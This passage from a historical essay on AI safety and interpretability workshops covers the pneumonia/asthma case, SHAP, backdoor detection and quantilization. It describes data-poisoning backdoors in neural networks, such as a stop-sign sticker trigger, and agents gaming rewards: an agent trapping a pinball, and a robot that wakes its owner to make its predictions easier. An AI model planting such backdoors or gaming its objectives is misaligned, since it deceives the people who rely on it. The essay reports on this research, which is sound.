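Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research spoke at both 2016 workshops. His talk in Barcelona included a medical case that he, Lou and colleagues had described in their 2015 paper *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard linear method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

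A less accurate system, which produced rules that people could read, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics this care.

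An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatics in the test data had received intensive care too. The danger came from a distributional shift that the model would cause once doctors acted on its predictions.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatics, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead because they could see the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

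Caruana and colleagues wanted to avoid this sacrifice of accuracy. They used a model of the form

*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Here E[*y*] is the probability that the patient dies, and *g* converts it into a risk score. The score starts at *β*₀. Each *fⱼ* is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers it, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a heat map showing the additional effect of a pair of features. For a dataset of 14,199 patients, the model had 46 features and 10 pairs, so a doctor could inspect all of it in 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model was about as accurate as they were.

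The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a doctor could see this on the graph and delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it. In his 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana called the original model correct for insurers but said it needed repair before doctors used it to make treatment decisions.

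### Shapley values and SHAP

Caruana's method requires a model that is readable from the start. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, worked on explaining the predictions of any model after the fact. Their paper was one of two that won a best paper award at the Barcelona workshop.

They explained a prediction by giving each feature credit for part of it. Suppose that a model predicts 10 when it knows no features, 30 when it knows only A, 20 when it knows only B, and 50 when it knows both. The credit for each feature depends on which one the model learns first:

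| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| B, then A | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

The averages are the Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's gains among its members. The two credits add up to 40, the difference between the starting prediction of 10 and the final one of 50. For *P* features, the credit of feature *i* is

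*φᵢ* = (1/*P*!) Σ [*f*(*B* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*B*)]

The sum covers all *P*! orders, *B* is the set of features that come before *i* in each order, and *f*(*B*) is the expected prediction given only the values of those features.

Lundberg and Lee gave three conditions that such credits should meet. The credits and the starting value should add up to the prediction. Two features that always contribute equally should receive equal credit. If a feature adds at least as much in one model as in another, regardless of which other features are known, its credit should be at least as large in the first model. The economist Peyton Young had proved in 1985 that only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

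Several existing methods approximate these values, including LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on similar cases. LIME gives some of these cases more weight than others, using a formula that its designers chose by judgement. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that yield Shapley values. For one decision tree, switching to these weights changed whether some features appeared to have raised or lowered the prediction. The new weights also reduced the computing needed for a good estimate, which matters because even 10 features have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

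The credits don't show, however, how much of a prediction comes from features acting in combination. In the example, A alone adds 20 and B alone adds 10, but together they add 40, so 10 points come from their combination. If the model had instead predicted 35 with A and 25 with B, their separate effects would have added up to the same prediction of 50, and the credits would still be 25 and 15. Meeting the three conditions also doesn't mean that people understand the result. Lundberg and Lee's experiments in the workshop paper measured how accurately and efficiently they could estimate the credits, and involved no human subjects.

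A year later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) named the approach SHAP, for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", and extended it to unify six earlier methods. Such a method could have shown that asthma lowered an individual patient's predicted risk in the neural networks of the 1990s, but a doctor would still have had to look at the right patients and recognize the problem.

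### The debate of December 2017

The Long Beach symposium included a debate on whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, argued that it is not, and Rich Caruana argued that it is. NeurIPS's listing, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), names three speakers, but Dan Simpson, a statistician who wrote about the debate on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018), counted four.

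The debate is poorly documented. Simpson relied on a Twitter summary, and the fullest account of the arguments is a comment under the post by an unnamed reader who had apparently heard the debate. Neither identified the fourth speaker or reported what Simard said. Another reader linked to what they believed was a recording.

According to the unnamed reader, LeCun mainly argued that testing is what matters in the end. He compared machine learning to medicine, where researchers test a drug in stages, starting with animals, and stop a trial if too many patients die or if the drug is clearly working. People took aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Simpson added that LeCun would rather have good predictions than good interpretability.

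Others had made points that support LeCun's position. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted that people can trust a thoroughly validated system without an explanation, and Lipton warned that insisting on transparency to win doctors' trust could get in the way of improving health care. LeCun took a similar view in a separate dispute at the same conference, over whether machine learning had become "alchemy". In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that engineering had almost always come before theoretical understanding.

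Caruana replied that some faults in the testing show up only if people can interpret the results, and gave the pneumonia case as an example. He had argued this more fully that August in his slides *Transparent ML* (2017). Most data contain "unexpected landmines", he wrote, and people cannot understand the data well enough to find them all. Collecting the correct data for asthma would also be unethical, presumably because doctors would have to withhold treatment. According to the reader's comment, LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

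The disagreement is largely about what kind of testing is possible. A clinical trial, unlike a test on old records, could have revealed the asthma problem, because the model's predictions would have affected the patients' care. But the researchers of the 1990s were choosing a model for such a trial, which might have revealed the problem only through the deaths of asthmatics. Caruana's example is therefore a strong argument for inspecting a model before a dangerous test, but a weaker one for requiring every model to be interpretable, since many tests are harmless.

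Simpson made a similar distinction. He thought interpretation was hugely important where new data come at a scientific or human cost, but saw no reason for it in a game like Go, where data are essentially unlimited and free. He also objected to the comparison with medicine, because the people who design drug trials plan for deaths and side effects, and he saw little sign of comparable design or ethics in predictive AI.

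Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins sat with Lipton on the symposium's other panel. The next day, at the safety-critical workshop, she raised a separate question in a talk titled *Is interpretability and explainability enough for safe and reliable decision making?* (2017).

### Both questions since 2017

Researchers have not settled on a definition of interpretability. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) moved the discussion from definitions to scientific practice, and used flawed earlier methods as cautionary tales. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) called the terminology misleading and criticized review papers for failing to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. Lundberg and Lee took the first approach, and Caruana took the second. In November 2025, *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* used Lipton's paper as a case study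 in how researchers think about the representations inside neural networks.

The fifth workshop in the ICML series took place in 2020. ICML lists Adrian Weller, who had helped run the first three Reliable Machine Learning workshops, as an organizer with Kim and Varshney. In 2025 NeurIPS hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks.

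Practice has largely followed LeCun's position that interpretability is not necessary. Companies release large neural networks based on test results, although nobody can read these models as a doctor could read Caruana's 56 graphs. Caruana's objection still applies wherever the test data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data.

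## The three safety workshops of 2019: AAAI, ICLR and IJCAI

In 2019, AAAI, ICLR and IJCAI each hosted a safety workshop that covered reliability, alignment, interpretability and security together. SafeAI at AAAI and AISafety at IJCAI shared four organizers and drew on safety engineering, the discipline of preventing accidents in aircraft, railways and power plants. Machine learning researchers organized Safe Machine Learning at ICLR, and four of the eight organizers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

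| Event | Organizers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAI, AAAI, Honolulu, 27 January | Huáscar Espinoza (CEA LIST, France), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Cambridge), Xiaowei Huang (Liverpool), José Hernández-Orallo (Universitat Politècnica de València), Mauricio Castillo-Effen (Lockheed Martin) | 22, in formal proceedings |
| Safe Machine Learning, ICLR, New Orleans, 6 May | Silvia Chiappa, Victoria Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato and Ray Jiang (DeepMind), Adrià Garriga-Alonso (Cambridge), Adrian Weller (Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute), Andrew Trask (Oxford), Christina Heinze-Deml (ETH Zürich) | 35, no formal proceedings |
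| AISafety, IJCAI, Macao, 11–12 August | Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Huang, Hernández-Orallo, Han Yu (Nanyang Technological University), Cynthia Chen (University of Hong Kong), Freddy Lecue (Thales), Richard Mallah (Future of Life Institute) | 21, in formal proceedings |

### SafeAI and AISafety

In their call for AAAI's Honolulu workshop, *SafeAI 2019*, the organizers described safety as a design principle and asked what experience industry already had with it. They wanted to connect short-term with long-term issues, and industry with academia. In IJCAI's *AISafety 2019*, they added that the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering are inadequate for learning systems that act in the physical world with growing autonomy.

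Both calls listed safety standards and certification alongside four of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety": negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift. Both also invited work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

In Honolulu, Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the US defense research agency, spoke on assured autonomy, and Francesca Rossi of IBM spoke on "ethically bounded AI". Ian Goodfellow spoke on adversarial robustness, as he had at two of the earlier workshops. According to the session list from CSER, which co-organized the event, the papers covered topics ranging from the number of situations a self-driving car must handle to the emergence of addictive behaviour in reinforcement learning agents.

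Unlike the ICML and NIPS workshops, SafeAI had formal proceedings. CEUR-WS, an online series for workshop papers, published *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) a week before the event, and it published the AISafety proceedings that July.

### Impossibility theorems

Peter Eckersley, of the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, gave an invited talk in Honolulu about a problem in ethics. Philosophers have proved that no formula for how good an outcome is for a population can satisfy all of people's strong moral intuitions. For example, ranking outcomes by total wellbeing can favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one that flourishes. Ranking by average wellbeing avoids this, but adding happy people lowers an outcome's rank if they are slightly less happy than average.

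Most machine learning systems maximize some formula. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argued that this makes the theorems a practical problem for any system that takes high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as a medical decision aid or an autonomous weapon. He thought such systems should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense.

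Eckersley proposed instead that systems be uncertain about their objectives. He turned the impossibility theorems into "uncertainty theorems", which set a minimum on how uncertain a system must be. For example, if five conditions cannot all hold, their probabilities of failing must add up to at least 1, so at least one condition has a 20% or greater chance of failing. In the off-switch game, a robot's uncertainty gave it a reason to wait for a human, but the robot could lose that uncertainty by learning what the human wants. Uncertainty that comes from conflicts among people's intuitions would presumably persist.

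### Detecting backdoors

A team from IBM Research won the best paper award, according to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), for *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). The paper deals with an attacker who tampers with training data. The attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them and label them as speed limits. A network trained on these data classifies ordinary signs correctly, so a normal test doesn't reveal the problem, but anyone can then make it misread a stop sign by attaching the sticker. This hidden weakness is called a backdoor. The attack is plausible because companies often collect training data from crowdworkers or customers.

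Chen and colleagues reasoned that the network labels both kinds of picture "speed limit" for different reasons. In a real speed limit sign it detects the features of speed limits, and in a poisoned picture it detects a stop sign and a sticker. The difference should be visible in the network's activations, the numbers that its units compute for each input. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
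2. Run all the training examples through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. For each class, compress the activations to ten numbers per example and split the examples into two clusters with *k*-means, a standard algorithm.
4. Train a new network without one of the clusters and use it to classify the examples left out. If more of them get their original label than any other single label, the cluster is probably legitimate. Otherwise it is probably poisoned, and the most common new label shows where the pictures came from.

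The last step is necessary because *k*-means produces two clusters even when the data are clean.

On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from legitimate examples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw images instead gave 58.6%. The method made no errors on traffic signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was a signature at the end of the review. Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether natural variety within a class would make the method less accurate, and accuracy stayed at 99.9% or higher. They repaired a network by giving the poisoned examples their correct labels and continuing training, which reduced the error rate from about a third to under 2%.

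Unlike earlier defenses, this one did not need a set of data known to be clean. But Chen and colleagues tested it on conspicuous triggers, against attackers who were not trying to evade it. They saw no obvious way around the defense and called for further work. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean examples do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

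### Safety assurance and the AI Safety Landscape

In Macao, John McDermid of the University of York gave the invited talk, "Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems", based on a paper with Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli. In safety engineering, assurance means giving a regulator or operator good reason to believe that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, usually through a structured argument backed by evidence. Engineers normally tie the evidence to written requirements. This is harder with a neural network, which learns from examples and may have no written requirements for most situations it meets.

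The programme went beyond engineering. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* lists a reinforcement learning session with a paper by Krakovna and three colleagues on penalizing side effects and one by Tom Everitt and colleagues on modeling proposals for safe AGI. With these papers, DeepMind researchers presented long-term work at a workshop organized largely by people from elsewhere.

The organizers devoted the second day to the AI Safety Landscape, a project to map the field and agree on its terms. McDermid also spoke that day, according to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019*. *AI Safety Landscape* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) summarizes that day's discussions and those at a second meeting in February 2020.

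One question was whether the map should include AGI. Some AGI problems, such as value alignment and explainability, have counterparts in existing systems. But AGI was still hypothetical, and participants thought problems that would appear only in more powerful systems might matter less to engineers and regulators in the near term. They also found that the draft categories omitted policy and governance. They had not decided whether the result should be a wiki or some other interactive tool. After two meetings the project was still mostly plans, though people from more than a dozen organizations had offered to contribute.

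### Specification, robustness and assurance

ICLR 2019 was the first edition of that conference with workshops on particular topics. The organizers of Safe Machine Learning divided the subject into three areas, which Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, laid out as follows:

| Area | Aim | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | State correctly what the system is for | Fairness, learning people's preferences, side effects, reward hacking |
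| Robustness | Keep the system working under disturbances | Safe exploration, adaptation to change, worst-case performance, formal verification |
| Assurance | Watch what the system does and keep control of it | Monitoring, interpretability, people's ability to interrupt the system, privacy |

"Assurance" has a broader meaning here than in McDermid's talk. It includes the tools for monitoring and stopping a system as well as the grounds for trusting it.

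The scheme came from DeepMind. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* credits it to Ortega and colleagues, and *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced their article in September 2018 as the blog's first post. DeepMind researchers had already used two of the categories, specification and robustness, to classify a set of small test environments, each with a performance measure hidden from the agent. A problem was one of specification if the agent's reward differed from that measure, and one of robustness if the two matched.

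In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had similarly separated wrong objectives from failures of learning despite a correct objective, but they had left out fairness and privacy, which the ICLR organizers included. The wider definition gave many more machine learning researchers a reason to submit. The scheme spread quickly. The Landscape organizers listed it as a related initiative, and *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 ICML tutorial, had the same three parts. ICML reserved tutorials for sufficiently mature areas, so the subject had gained some standing since 2016.

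The ICLR event had strong links to the earlier machine learning workshops. Weller had helped run three of them, and ICLR named Steinhardt, Milli and Christiano among the reviewers. Huang, who co-organized both SafeAI and AISafety, was also a reviewer, so the two groups were not completely separate.

### Quantilization

In Phoenix in 2016, Jessica Taylor presented the quantilizer, which ranks a trusted source's actions by the stated objective and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) used human demonstrations as the trusted source and investigated when quantilization prevents a system from gaming its objective.

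Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer keeps only a fraction *q* of the trusted policy's behaviour and scales it up so that the probabilities add up to 1. Therefore

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

If each action does some harm *h*(*a*), which is never negative, then multiplying by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

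Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted policy. With *q* = 0.1 the limit is tenfold, so if people cause a certain accident once in 10,000 attempts, the quantilizer will cause it at most once in 1,000. An ordinary optimizer has no such limit. It will always choose the action that causes the accident if that action scores highest.

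The guarantee is more useful the less harm the trusted policy does. Suppose people average 20 points on the stated objective, the best tenth of their attempts average 40, and they do an average of 1 point of unmeasured harm. Imitating them yields 20 − 1 = 19, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 is guaranteed at least 40 − 10 = 30. If they do 3 points of harm instead, imitation yields 17, but the quantilizer is guaranteed only 10.

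The guarantee also requires a limit on how good the unmeasured effects can be. Otherwise, people's behaviour may include large hidden benefits and harms that cancel out on average, and the best tenth may contain only the harms. Carey proved that without limits on the unmeasured effects, only imitation has a guarantee. If the harms are limited but the benefits are not, either imitation or ordinary optimization has a better guarantee than the quantilizer.

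Carey tested the method on three games, giving the agent a reward that differed from the true goal:

| Game | Reward given | True goal | What the optimizer did | Quantilizer compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at *q* = 0.01, otherwise similar |
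| Video Pinball | Game score | Score well without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the optimizer on the true goal in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. Video Pinball was the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. The paper's results do not support Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, or Krakovna's report that it did better than both imitation and reinforcement learning in every environment. A quantilizer that loses to imitation has little practical use, since imitation is simpler and safer. The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

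### Joining near-term and long-term research

A main goal of the ICLR workshop was to bring together people working on problems with existing systems and people working on problems with much more capable ones. About 100 people came. Of the 35 accepted papers, Krakovna classed 5 as long-term safety or value alignment and 30 as near-term. Of the near-term papers, 14 were about adversarial examples, 5 about interpretability, and the other 11 about safe reinforcement learning, other kinds of robustness, fairness, verification and privacy. This reflected the submissions, since half of the near-term ones were about adversarial examples.

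Goodfellow, who had done much to establish that topic, used his talk to ask for a change of direction. Researchers usually assumed that an attacker could make only small changes to an input, for instance by altering each pixel of an image by no more than a fixed amount. This assumption makes attacks easy to define and compare, but real attackers can also do things like put a sticker on a stop sign, as in the IBM team's experiments. Goodfellow encouraged researchers to study more realistic threat models, meaning assumptions about what an attacker can do, as did the panel on research priorities. He also argued for defenses that change over time.

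The panelists found some common ground between the two communities. They thought progress in interpretability would help with every safety problem, and that work on adversarial examples could contribute to value alignment, because reward hacking can amount to finding adversarial examples for the reward function. In an invited talk, Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argued that interpretability need not reduce accuracy and helps researchers in all areas of safety.

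But the panel also warned that even where the problems are similar, some solutions to near-term problems may not be general enough to help with value alignment. A paper that David Krueger presented at the workshop illustrates the difficulty. A household robot has to predict whether its owner will want coffee, and it discovers that waking the owner early makes the prediction easier. If it does so, the robot itself causes a distributional shift. The usual remedies help a system perform well after its data have changed, but they don't address an incentive to change the data. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the behaviour in experiments and showed a way to avoid it.

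Another of the long-term papers is better evidence for the organizers' hope. Kenton and colleagues trained agents in a few simple grid worlds and measured how often they had catastrophes in new ones. Combining several models helped, as did using a classifier to block dangerous actions, and both are ordinary machine learning techniques. But the test was small, and neither paper could show what would happen with much more capable systems.

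### General safety workshops after 2019

SafeAI returned in 2020, when its organizers called AISafety a "sister" workshop. AISafety met online in August 2021 (Espinoza, Pedroza and colleagues, 2021, *The IJCAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2021)*). AISafety does not appear in IJCAI's 2025 or 2026 programmes. The ICLR workshop seems to have had no second edition under its original name.

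In 2025, IJCAI had no general safety workshop, although it hosted one on trust in societies of AI agents. At its Mexico City site that year, NeurIPS hosted workshops on trustworthy foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks, and on safe robots. By 2026 all five conferences had workshops with broad safety themes, many of them about agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence:

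| Conference | Broad safety workshops in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AAAI | How Can We Trust and Control Agentic AI? |
| ICLR | Agents in the Wild; Principled Design for Trustworthy AI |
| ICML | Agents in the Wild (second edition); Trustworthy AI for Good; Technical AI Governance Research |
| IJCAI | Safe Agentic AI Framework and Ecosystem Roadmapping; RobustifAI; TRUST-AI; Safe Physical AI |
| NeurIPS | Agents in the Wild (third edition); Trustworthy AI for Good; Trustworthy AI Evaluation |

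The ICLR workshop Principled Design for Trustworthy AI is probably the closest successor to Safe Machine Learning, since it covers interpretability, robustness and safety together. Agents in the Wild is about the safety and security of agents in real use, and its name resembles that of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild.

Workshop organizers now face much more competition. Neu and Paquette wrote in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they had room for 44 of 247 proposals, and that at least 60 proposals had some variation of "agentic AI" in the title. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 477 for its meetings in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, planned for 11 to 13 December 2026.

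Researchers also have alternatives to conference workshops. dblp's index of AAAI's 2026 proceedings lists a special track on AI alignment. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, holds its own meetings around the big conferences. Its *San Diego Alignment Workshop* took place on 1 and 2 December 2025, immediately before NeurIPS, and its *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* took place on 6 July, the day before ICML's main sessions began.
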